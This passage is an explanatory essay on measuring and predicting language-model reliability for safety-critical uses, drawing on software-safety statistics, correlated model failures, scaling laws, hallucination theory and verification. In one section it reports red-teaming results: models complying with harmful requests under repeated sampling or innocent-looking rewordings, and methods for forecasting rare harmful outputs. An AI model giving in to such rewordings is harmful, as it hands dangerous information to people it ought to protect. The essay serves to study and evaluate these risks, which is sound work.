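If the limit applies to all software, it is not an argument against language models in particular. Airliners fly with software whose failure rate nobody has proved by testing. Their engineers also rely on other evidence, such as code they can read, small changes to trusted designs, and simple safety functions kept separate from the rest. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that all this could establish a failure rate of one in a billion, but it does strengthen the case for safety. Language models provide less of this evidence, and they also make test results harder to interpret.

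A test is evidence only about inputs like those in the test. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, says that past operation can be used as evidence only if future inputs have the same distribution as the past ones and someone noticed every failure. A condition that matters can easily go unnoticed. In Ladkin's example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. That program had a limited set of inputs, whereas a language model accepts any text, so the distribution can change when a hospital adopts a new form or doctors start pasting in whole letters instead of typing questions.

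Models also change often. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) recommends treating a program as new after every fix, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. If the supplier of the hospital assistant updates its model every three months, each version answers about 250,000 questions. Even if every answer is right, the hospital can never show an error rate below about one in 83,000. Ten years of good service do not improve that figure unless someone can justify carrying evidence over from one version to the next. The hospital could insist on a frozen version, but it would then miss the supplier's corrections.

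The third difference is that nobody can read a model's design. The reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has about 100,000 lines of code. Analysts examined the code with a software tool, although the tool could not analyse some of the more complex parts. Experts combined the results with tests and with records of how programmers had written the code. According to Littlewood, they agreed that the evidence supported a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, but not the original requirement of one in 10,000. The lower standard was enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant. No analyst can read through a language model's billions of adjustable numbers in the same way to see what it will do with a particular request.

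A smaller difference is that a model's answers vary randomly, so a test with one answer per question can miss a failure. Experiments on the consistency of agents measure how much this matters in practice.

### 97 percent and one in a billion

Besides using mismatched units, the National Academies' comparison sets the accuracy of a single component, 97 percent per image, against a target for a whole system, an error rate of one in a billion. The whole system may include radar, a comparison with the previous image and a way to stop safely.

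The classifier's figure is also a poor measure of danger. It comes from a 2019 paper and counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The first guess was right only about 84 percent of the time. But many mistakes on this benchmark, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would make no difference to how a car drives. At a 3 percent error rate, a classifier processing ten images a second would make over 1,000 mistakes an hour, but few would cause an accident, because the camera usually captures the same object again a moment later.

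The Academies' practical conclusion holds despite these objections. If both figures were per image and every error mattered, the rest of the system would have to catch all but one in every 30 million of the classifier's errors. Even if the true gap is thousands of times smaller, improving the classifier alone is unlikely to close it. However, the comparison does not show that a system with such a classifier is unsafe.

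One in a billion is also the wrong target for many safety systems. A protective system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so it should be judged by how often it fails when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of safety integrity and sets separate failure limits for functions that act on demand and functions that run continuously. The table shows the limits as Ladkin lists them and the testing each would need at 95 percent confidence.

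| Level | Failures on demand: fewer than | Failure-free demands needed | Failures in continuous use: fewer than | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million hours | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

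The standard sets these limits for complete safety functions, including the hardware, not for software alone. Even so, some of the tests in the columns for demands are feasible. To be 99 percent confident that a system fails no more than once per 10,000 demands, a tester needs 46,000 demands without a failure, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran such a test on the Sizewell software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once per 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

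A language model could have a protective role of this kind. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists miss ten dangerous prescriptions a year, and a model that screens prescriptions after them misses one in 100 of those. A dangerous prescription would then reach a patient about once in ten years. The hospital could show that miss rate with 300 dangerous test prescriptions if the model caught them all. But the 300 would have to resemble the prescriptions that pharmacists miss, which are probably harder to catch than average.

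### Why models cannot simply check each other

If one model is not reliable enough, it is tempting to ask several and compare their answers. The arithmetic looks very good when failures are independent. Two models that each fail once in 100 requests will both fail on the same request once in 10,000. For three programs that vote, the system fails when at least two of them do, which has a probability of

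3p² − 2p³

If each program has a one in a million probability of failing, this probability is about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system running once a second would then fail with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If the programs don't fail independently, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

The effect of dependence is easy to calculate for two models with the same failure probability p:

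probability that both fail = p² + c × p × (1 − p)

Here c is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of models on a panel of nine that judged the same items. If two models that each fail once in 100 requests had that correlation, they would fail together about once in 250 requests, 40 times as often as if they were independent. The panel's nine votes were worth about two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items.

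Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven in every 10,000 inputs, and several of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

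Programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because programmers make similar mistakes. A less obvious reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each program fails on half of the hard ones at random, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 200. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 40,000 inputs. Instead they fail together once in 400, because both fail only on the same 1 percent.

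In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies. They tested 48 programs on a million inputs, after each program had passed 200 trial cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometry error. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle.

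Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, over half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one program that a longer acceptance test would probably have caught. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models and 224 programming problems and similarly found that failures were not independent and that mixing different models helped only partly.

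*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of models' answers, supports the same conclusion. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

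This makes a second model a less reliable check for a hospital. If two models disagree, a person can look into it, but if both give the same wrong answer, there is no warning. Better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones on which both models agree. Kim and colleagues studied exam-style questions and models that are now old, so their percentages may not apply to current models in a clinic.

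More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. Weak models outvoting the strong one may explain part of the difference. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

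*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and identifies a limit on any method of choosing among their answers. No vote or selection rule can get a question right if every model gets it wrong. The paper found such questions among open-ended ones in mathematics, code and science, and correlations between pairs of models understated their share by a factor of between 2.5 and 8.3. That share fell almost to zero with multiple-choice questions, even for the same science questions, likely because at least one of 67 models will pick the right option by luck. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how well a group of models guards against errors.

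Engineers cannot solve this problem by measuring the correlation between failures precisely, because proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

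A more promising kind of backup is one that is too simple to contain many faults. Sizewell B has a hard-wired secondary system behind its software. Littlewood shows how engineers could use this in a calculation. Suppose the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple one has any fault at all. Even if a faulty backup always failed together with the main system, the combined probability of failure would be

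1/10,000 × 1/100 = one in a million

This still assumes that a flaw in the backup is unrelated to whether the main system fails, but that is easier to believe than independence between two complex programs. In a hospital, the backup could be a fixed table of maximum doses that blocks any larger dose the model recommends. The table would not catch a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient, so this approach works only for dangers that a simple rule can describe.

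### Forecasting failures that no one has seen

The rule of three uses very little of the information in a test, because it treats every success alike. A model may be almost certain to answer one question correctly and barely get another right. If testers can measure how close the model came to failing, they may be able to forecast failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method has four steps.

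1. Testers choose a behaviour to look for, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas, and collect perhaps 1,000 queries.
2. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will show the behaviour. They can ask the same query many times or calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.
3. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). On a graph of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, the points should lie close to a straight line.
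4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, with −ln p falling by another third for each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Testers might make this forecast without having seen any failures.

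Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all their settings for this task, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. A factor of ten is a large error for a safety engineer, but it's much better than no estimate, and overestimating the probability is less dangerous than underestimating it.

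In the second step, a tester may have to ask a query tens of thousands of times to see a rare answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable in the altered model as in the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated asking, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's adjustable numbers, which companies rarely give to customers.

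Angell and colleagues also show that a single answer can be misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. When they took only its most probable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74 percent. Wording also affected compliance: Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with one request about once in a million tries, but it complied 19 percent of the time with the most effective of 25 innocent-looking rewordings.

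Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could end up on both sides.

Both methods assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when that distribution changes. They also forecast to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Testers must also define the failure beforehand and recognise it when it occurs, which is easier for a poison-gas recipe than for a subtly wrong discharge summary.

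Still, these forecasts are evidence against the broad claim that nobody can predict how language models fail. They were often roughly right about how bad the worst cases would be, before anyone had seen those cases. A hospital that kept a month of real questions could make a similar forecast for one kind of error, such as leaving out an allergy, and check it against the following months. The hospital would learn much less about failures at a second hospital with different patients and records, where no one had yet tried the model.

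## What theory explains about how language models fail

Theory provides some of the knowledge that would carry over from one hospital to another. Researchers can predict a model's average error before they train it, and they can prove that a newly trained model will get certain kinds of facts wrong. They still can't say which requests a finished model will fail on.

### What scaling laws predict

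Developers track a model's error during training with a number called the loss. For each token in a test passage, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100 percent gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.3. A scaling law predicts the average loss over many tokens. The standard formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

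L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Researchers find the other five values by training many smaller models and fitting a curve to the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a sentence. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training text grows. In the original fit, α was about 0.34, so doubling the model's size cuts the second term by about a fifth.

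A company can use the formula to decide how large a model to train before it spends the money. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grew as the gap in computing power widened between the models used to fit it and the model to be predicted. No one knows why the curves have this shape, either. According to Simon and colleagues, no method can yet reliably calculate the formula's exponents from the data and the design of the network, so researchers have to measure them.

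The formula cannot show which task will fail, because it averages over every token. Suppose a discharge summary has 1,000 tokens, and one of them is the dose of a blood thinner. If the model's probability for the correct dose drops from 90 percent to 10 percent, the dose will usually be wrong, but the average loss rises by only ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. When the average loss is around 2, that is a 0.1 percent increase, and slightly better predictions of punctuation elsewhere would offset it.

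*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how well the loss predicts performance on particular tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the other 28 it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. On one test of common-sense questions, performance rose steadily in one research group's results and went up and down in another's, although both groups trained their models on the same text.

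In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how a language model's scores will change during training. The network uses the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 individual words, instead of their average, along with the model's scores so far. From the first fifth of a training run, it predicted accuracy over the rest of the run on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual curve had an average error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as an input. The network also worked on tasks and types of model that were not in its training data.

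This is evidence that performance can be predicted without explaining why models improve. But the predictions cover only exam scores, and only for models with at most 12 billion parameters. An error of two percentage points is 20 times as large as a failure rate of one in 1,000, and a score does not show which questions the model will get wrong.

### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of neural networks is emerging, and they cite scaling laws as one of five lines of evidence. They call the theory "learning mechanics" because they expect it to describe training much as physics describes moving objects.

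| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly | A network built only from linear units learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later |
| Limits that make the mathematics easier | With infinitely many units in each layer, researchers can describe the units as a population and ignore individual ones |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws |
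| An understanding of training settings | Developers can find the best size for each training adjustment on a small model and use it on a large one |
| Behaviour that different networks share | Image generators with different designs turn the same random starting point into nearly identical pictures |

Most of this work concerns how networks learn. It already saves developers some trial and error, but it does not predict what a finished model will do when a nurse types an unusual abbreviation. Simon and colleagues accept that the networks theorists understand are very primitive compared with language models, and that extending the theory to language models will take considerable time. They also list a theory of natural data as an open problem. Such a theory matters a great deal for predicting failures, because a model's mistakes depend on the text it learned from.

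They hope the theory will help with safety in three ways. It would identify the quantities that matter, which would help regulators, who find it hard to write rules for a technology that nobody can describe clearly. It would give firmer foundations to interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. And it would let people who understood it oversee AI systems without having to trust the systems to police themselves. They also want the theory to include the limits of where it applies, which would be especially useful to an engineer trying to define an operating domain.

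Theorists have a good reason to favour predictions about the average case. Older theories of learning gave strict limits on the worst case, but large networks perform much better than those limits suggest, so the limits are far too pessimistic to help anyone design a network.

Safety engineers often need to know the worst case. One infusion pump might always deliver 1 percent too much of a drug. Another might deliver exactly the right dose 999 times out of 1,000 and ten times the intended dose once. The second pump's average error is slightly lower, at 0.9 percent, but it is the one that could kill somebody. Averages also depend on the mix of inputs, and an attacker can choose the worst input.

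However, engineers do not always need an absolute guarantee. IEC 61508 sets limits on failure rates, and a theory of averages could help engineers meet them if it predicted how often large errors occur as well as the typical error. For the second pump, that would mean predicting the one-in-1,000 tenfold overdose. Current theory cannot predict such rare errors in language models. Some statistical forecasts do, but they assume that the test questions resemble future use.

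### The argument that no theory is possible

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a tractable theory of a large trained network is impossible. On this view, a few tests by themselves provide little information about the thousands of situations a device will meet. They are valuable because they confirm a theory that also covers untested situations. People should believe a theory only if it is simple compared with the data it explains. But a theory of a network would have to list billions of connection strengths, so it could never be simple. The only way to find out what the network does with an input is to run it.

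Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but its next answer could still be wrong because nobody knows of any pattern in the table. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers know its method and can prove that it works for every pair of numbers.

A network's many parts do not rule out a simple theory. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but one short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Scaling laws already do something similar for one property of networks. Training also selects connection strengths that work on a vast number of examples, which can produce a general method, so a network is unlike a table of unknown origin. Simon and colleagues cite studies of small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers examined the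 inner workings of these networks and found that they compute the answer by combining waves of different frequencies.

Worden also undervalues testing. If a tester picks 3,000 multiplication problems at random and the table gets them all right, the rule of three applies even without a theory of how the table works. The paper's own exceptions depend on this kind of evidence. Worden accepts that a self-driving taxi can be safe if its expected safety is better than a human driver's, and the only way to measure that is on a sample of journeys.

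The argument is much stronger for inputs that come from a different source than the test inputs. If the tester used only numbers below 1,000, the result doesn't show what happens with larger ones, and someone would have to know the method or run more tests to find out. The same is true for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test.

Worden proposes enclosing the network in a controlling system that can veto its outputs, and basing the safety case on the controller, which engineers can understand. A fixed table of maximum doses uses the same idea. The approach is harder to apply when the harm depends on how people react to the model's outputs. According to the paper, the controller would then need a model of human social life, and building one would be a major research project.

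### Why models give false answers

The most precise theory of a particular failure concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect two tasks: producing a correct statement and judging whether a given statement is correct. Anyone with a language model can use it as a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If the model makes a poor judge, it must also produce errors:

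error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. V is the number of valid answers, and E here is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, V/E is very small because there are 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their true share of the text.

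For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appears only once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. For example, if a birdwatcher sees most species in a wood only once, there are probably many others the birdwatcher has not seen.

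The full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. With a 20 percent share and a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 percent for 100 million training examples and about 8 percent for one million.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in training. Neither assumption is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be even higher without them. The important assumption is that δ is small, which is reasonable after the first stage of training, because that stage rewards the model for matching the probabilities in the text. If the model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, so training would tend to correct this. The second stage has other goals. GPT-4, for example, was well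 calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less so after the second.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the bound that did not include questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that version becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough compared with the number of possible statements. It also separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often, which is the one an engineer needs.

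A finished product can still avoid false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never gives one, because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the program imitates ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large. The theorem limits models that faithfully reproduce the probabilities of text, which a hospital does not particularly need.

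Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way developers test models for the false answers that remain. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 1 percent chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then has an expected score of

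p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting a dose right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

Abstaining when unsure works only if the model is well calibrated, and it can also do harm. An assistant for emergency calls that answers "I don't know" half the time is not much use, even if it never states a falsehood. Abstention also does little to prevent errors with other causes. Kalai and colleagues list false statements in the training text, questions unlike those in training, problems too hard to compute, and models poorly suited to a task. As an example of the last, they report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through the letters one at a time, counted them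 correctly.

Still, an engineer can use the theory to predict which facts a model is more likely to get wrong. A model is more likely to be wrong about a drug interaction that appears once in its training text than about the usual dose of aspirin. A hospital could connect the model to a drug database for rarely mentioned facts, or require a pharmacist to check them. To predict the actual error rate, the engineer would have to count how often each fact appears in the training text, which suppliers seldom let customers see.

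### Whether larger models become reliable

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that even if scaling laws hold, building larger models to reach whatever reliability is needed would take far too many resources. When error falls in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where N is the amount of resources, cutting it to a tenth means multiplying N by 10 to the power 1/α. For Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many random trials, α is one half, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many trials. Scientists already consider that demanding. For language models, Coveney and Succi use a generous α of 0.1, based on measurements from 2020, and a tenfold improvement then takes ten billion times the resources. For computing power alone, the measured exponent was 0.05, which gives a factor of 10²⁰.

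They also suggest why the exponents are low. A network can learn complicated patterns because it turns inputs that follow a simple bell curve into outputs with a much less regular distribution, in which large deviations may be more common. The same property may let errors build up. Larger data sets also contain more coincidental patterns. This explanation is plausible, but they support it mainly with general arguments about complex systems rather than measurements of language models.

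The calculation treats the loss as the rate of wrong answers. Coveney and Succi concede that the two differ, since a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often makes no difference to the answer. The distinction matters because, in the 2022 fit of the scaling formula, most of a large model's loss is E, the part due to the unpredictability of text. A model could give every drug dose correctly and still be unable to predict which of two equally good phrases a doctor will write.

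Applying the argument only to the two terms that can shrink gives exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. Cutting both terms to a tenth would require a model about 900 times as large and about 4,000 times as much text, or roughly three million times the computation. That is still impractical, but far below 10²⁰.

Coveney and Succi also leave out models that generate intermediate working, whose performance they say is even harder to assess. But they report that GPT-4.5, which relied on sheer size, brought no substantial gain in mathematics and science, in contrast to models trained to reason. This supports the claim that size alone is a slow way to achieve reliability, but it weakens the broader claim that language models can't become reliable enough for science, because developers have other methods. The paper describes one, in which a model proposes answers and separate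 software checks them. A mathematician with a proof checker can use this method, but it is much less available to a hospital that wants summaries of patient records.

### Estimating uncertainty from the network itself

A model that is sometimes wrong would be much safer if each answer came with a trustworthy margin of error. Scientists routinely calculate such margins for simulations by varying uncertain inputs and measuring how much the result changes. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes how Peter Coveney, Wouter Edeling and colleagues did this for CovidSim, a simulation that influenced British policy early in the pandemic. Three of its 940 parameters accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. Each of the three had a real-world meaning, such as the delay before a suspected case starts isolating, so experts could judge which values were plausible.

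The adjustable numbers in a neural network have no such meaning, and there are too many to vary one by one. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) vary them in combination instead.

1. They start with a trained network and find a few "directions" that strongly affect its error. A direction is a recipe for changing all the numbers together, for example raising one by 0.2 while lowering another by 0.1.
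2. They calculate how far the network could plausibly move in each direction. The more strongly a change affects the error on the training data, the smaller the plausible range.
3. They create many slightly altered networks within these ranges and give them all the same input. The spread of their answers is the margin of error.
4. They add directions until the 90 percent margins contain the true answer for at least 90 percent of a set of examples kept out of training.

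In the second step, the plausible variance in a direction is

σ² = 1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²)

where λ is the sensitivity of the error to that direction, σ₀² is the variance assumed before looking at the data, and β is the weight given to the data. In standard Bayesian statistics β grows with the number of training examples, so a large data set makes the variance in the most sensitive directions almost zero. The method then has to include many less important directions, or it reports margins that are too narrow. Edeling and Coveney stop β from growing.

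The test network has about a million adjustable numbers and predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Three directions were enough to reach the 90 percent target. With the standard weighting, 50 directions produced margins that contained only about 60 percent of the true values.

This is a large reduction, but the researchers measured the success rate on the same 103 concrete samples they had used to choose the number of directions. The margins also depend on those samples being typical, so a builder using a new kind of cement would need to check the margins against new samples.

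The closest Edeling and Coveney came to testing a chatbot was a network that writes chemical structures as strings of characters and has 1.6 million adjustable numbers. Unchanged, the network produced 8,692 valid structures in 10,000 attempts. When they varied it in three directions, the count fell to 4,435. This shows how sensitive the network is to such changes, but not whether the method can identify a wrong answer. Highfield, who has written with Coveney, notes that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations. Edeling and Coveney leave to future work fine-tuned language models, which have at least hundreds of times as many adjustable numbers.

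### What interpretability can establish

Interpretability researchers try to identify the internal signals that produce a model's behaviour. They can test an explanation by changing a signal and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. They have worked with much larger models than those used to test the uncertainty method.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) applies this approach to hallucination in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It examines the internal computations that lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Tripling the strength of the intervention lowered the rate of such answers in all ten models, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 38 percent to 15 percent in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 43 percent to 41 percent in a Gemma model of the same size. Making the intervention ten times as strong brought the Qwen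 model's rate back up to 37 percent. An engineer could not assume that a setting that works for one model will work for another.

In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found a signal that makes the model decline to answer by default. Recognising a familiar name suppresses this signal. If the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, it may give a false answer instead of declining. This explains one kind of error well and suggests which questions are risky. But the team said its methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

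Simon and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science". Researchers often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal signals, or that only a few parts of the network matter for a given task, but they don't know exactly when these assumptions hold. By late 2026, researchers can show that a particular signal contributes to a particular failure, even in large models, but not that they have found every signal that could cause that failure. For a safety case, an engineer could use interpretability to decide what to test, but not to claim that a failure will never happen.

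### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. A basic method works through the network one unit at a time, calculating the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. Suppose a unit calculates 2a − 3b, where a is between 1 and 1.2 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest possible result is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the largest is 2 × 1.2 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.1. These two calculations cover infinitely many inputs, which testing inputs one by one could not do.

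A method that tracks only the range of values each unit can take produces ranges that are wider than they should be. Suppose a unit's result can vary by 0.7 and a later unit subtracts that result from itself. The true answer is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.7 to 0.7. Over many layers, the range can become so wide that the proof is useless. Verification tools reduce the problem by splitting the range into smaller parts and checking each one, but the number of parts can double with every split.

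*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between tools for verifying neural networks, in which eight teams tackled 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones. Over the years, the problems have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. Network size alone can mislead, because how much the tool has to prove also matters. A tool can prove that a small collision-avoidance network always advises a hard right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. For a large image classifier, the proof typically covers only tiny changes to one picture.

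Language models are much larger still, and their design makes the ranges harder to control. Researchers are trying several ways round this. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the calculation over many processors, using techniques developed for training large models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) works towards verifying language models through a simpler kind of mathematical machine. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for limits that hold with a stated probability. Such limits are weaker than a worst-case guarantee but may be enough for uses that can tolerate some rate of failure.

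Even with more computing power, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. A tool could in principle prove that a model gives the same answer however a doctor rewords a letter. If each of 500 words has one acceptable synonym, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ versions of the letter, which is far too many to test, but a proof could cover them all. However, the model might give the same wrong answer to every version. For a task such as summarising patient records, engineers have no complete specification for the tool to check the model against. They can more easily write a specification for a small network with a narrow job, or for the ordinary software that limits what a language model can do.

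## Experiments on how reliably language models behave

When researchers cannot predict a model's failures from theory, they have to run the model and count them. In most tests, they ask each question once and report the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model would still answer those questions correctly if they were asked again or worded differently.

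Suppose two hospital assistants each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. The first always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, perhaps those about children's doses, so the hospital can identify them and send them to a pharmacist. The second has an 80 percent chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. Its chance of at least one right answer in five tries is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, but its chance of five right answers in a row is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Because its errors are random, the hospital can't pick out a group of questions to keep away from it.

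### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University set out to measure such differences. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries judge their equipment, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve measurements.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
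|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Whether it succeeds each time, which actions it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | The accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, whether it is more confident on tasks it gets right, and a score that combines the two |
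| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" more broadly than safety engineers do. They argue that the engineers' definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what mix of tasks an agent will face. They present their measurements as a working substitute.

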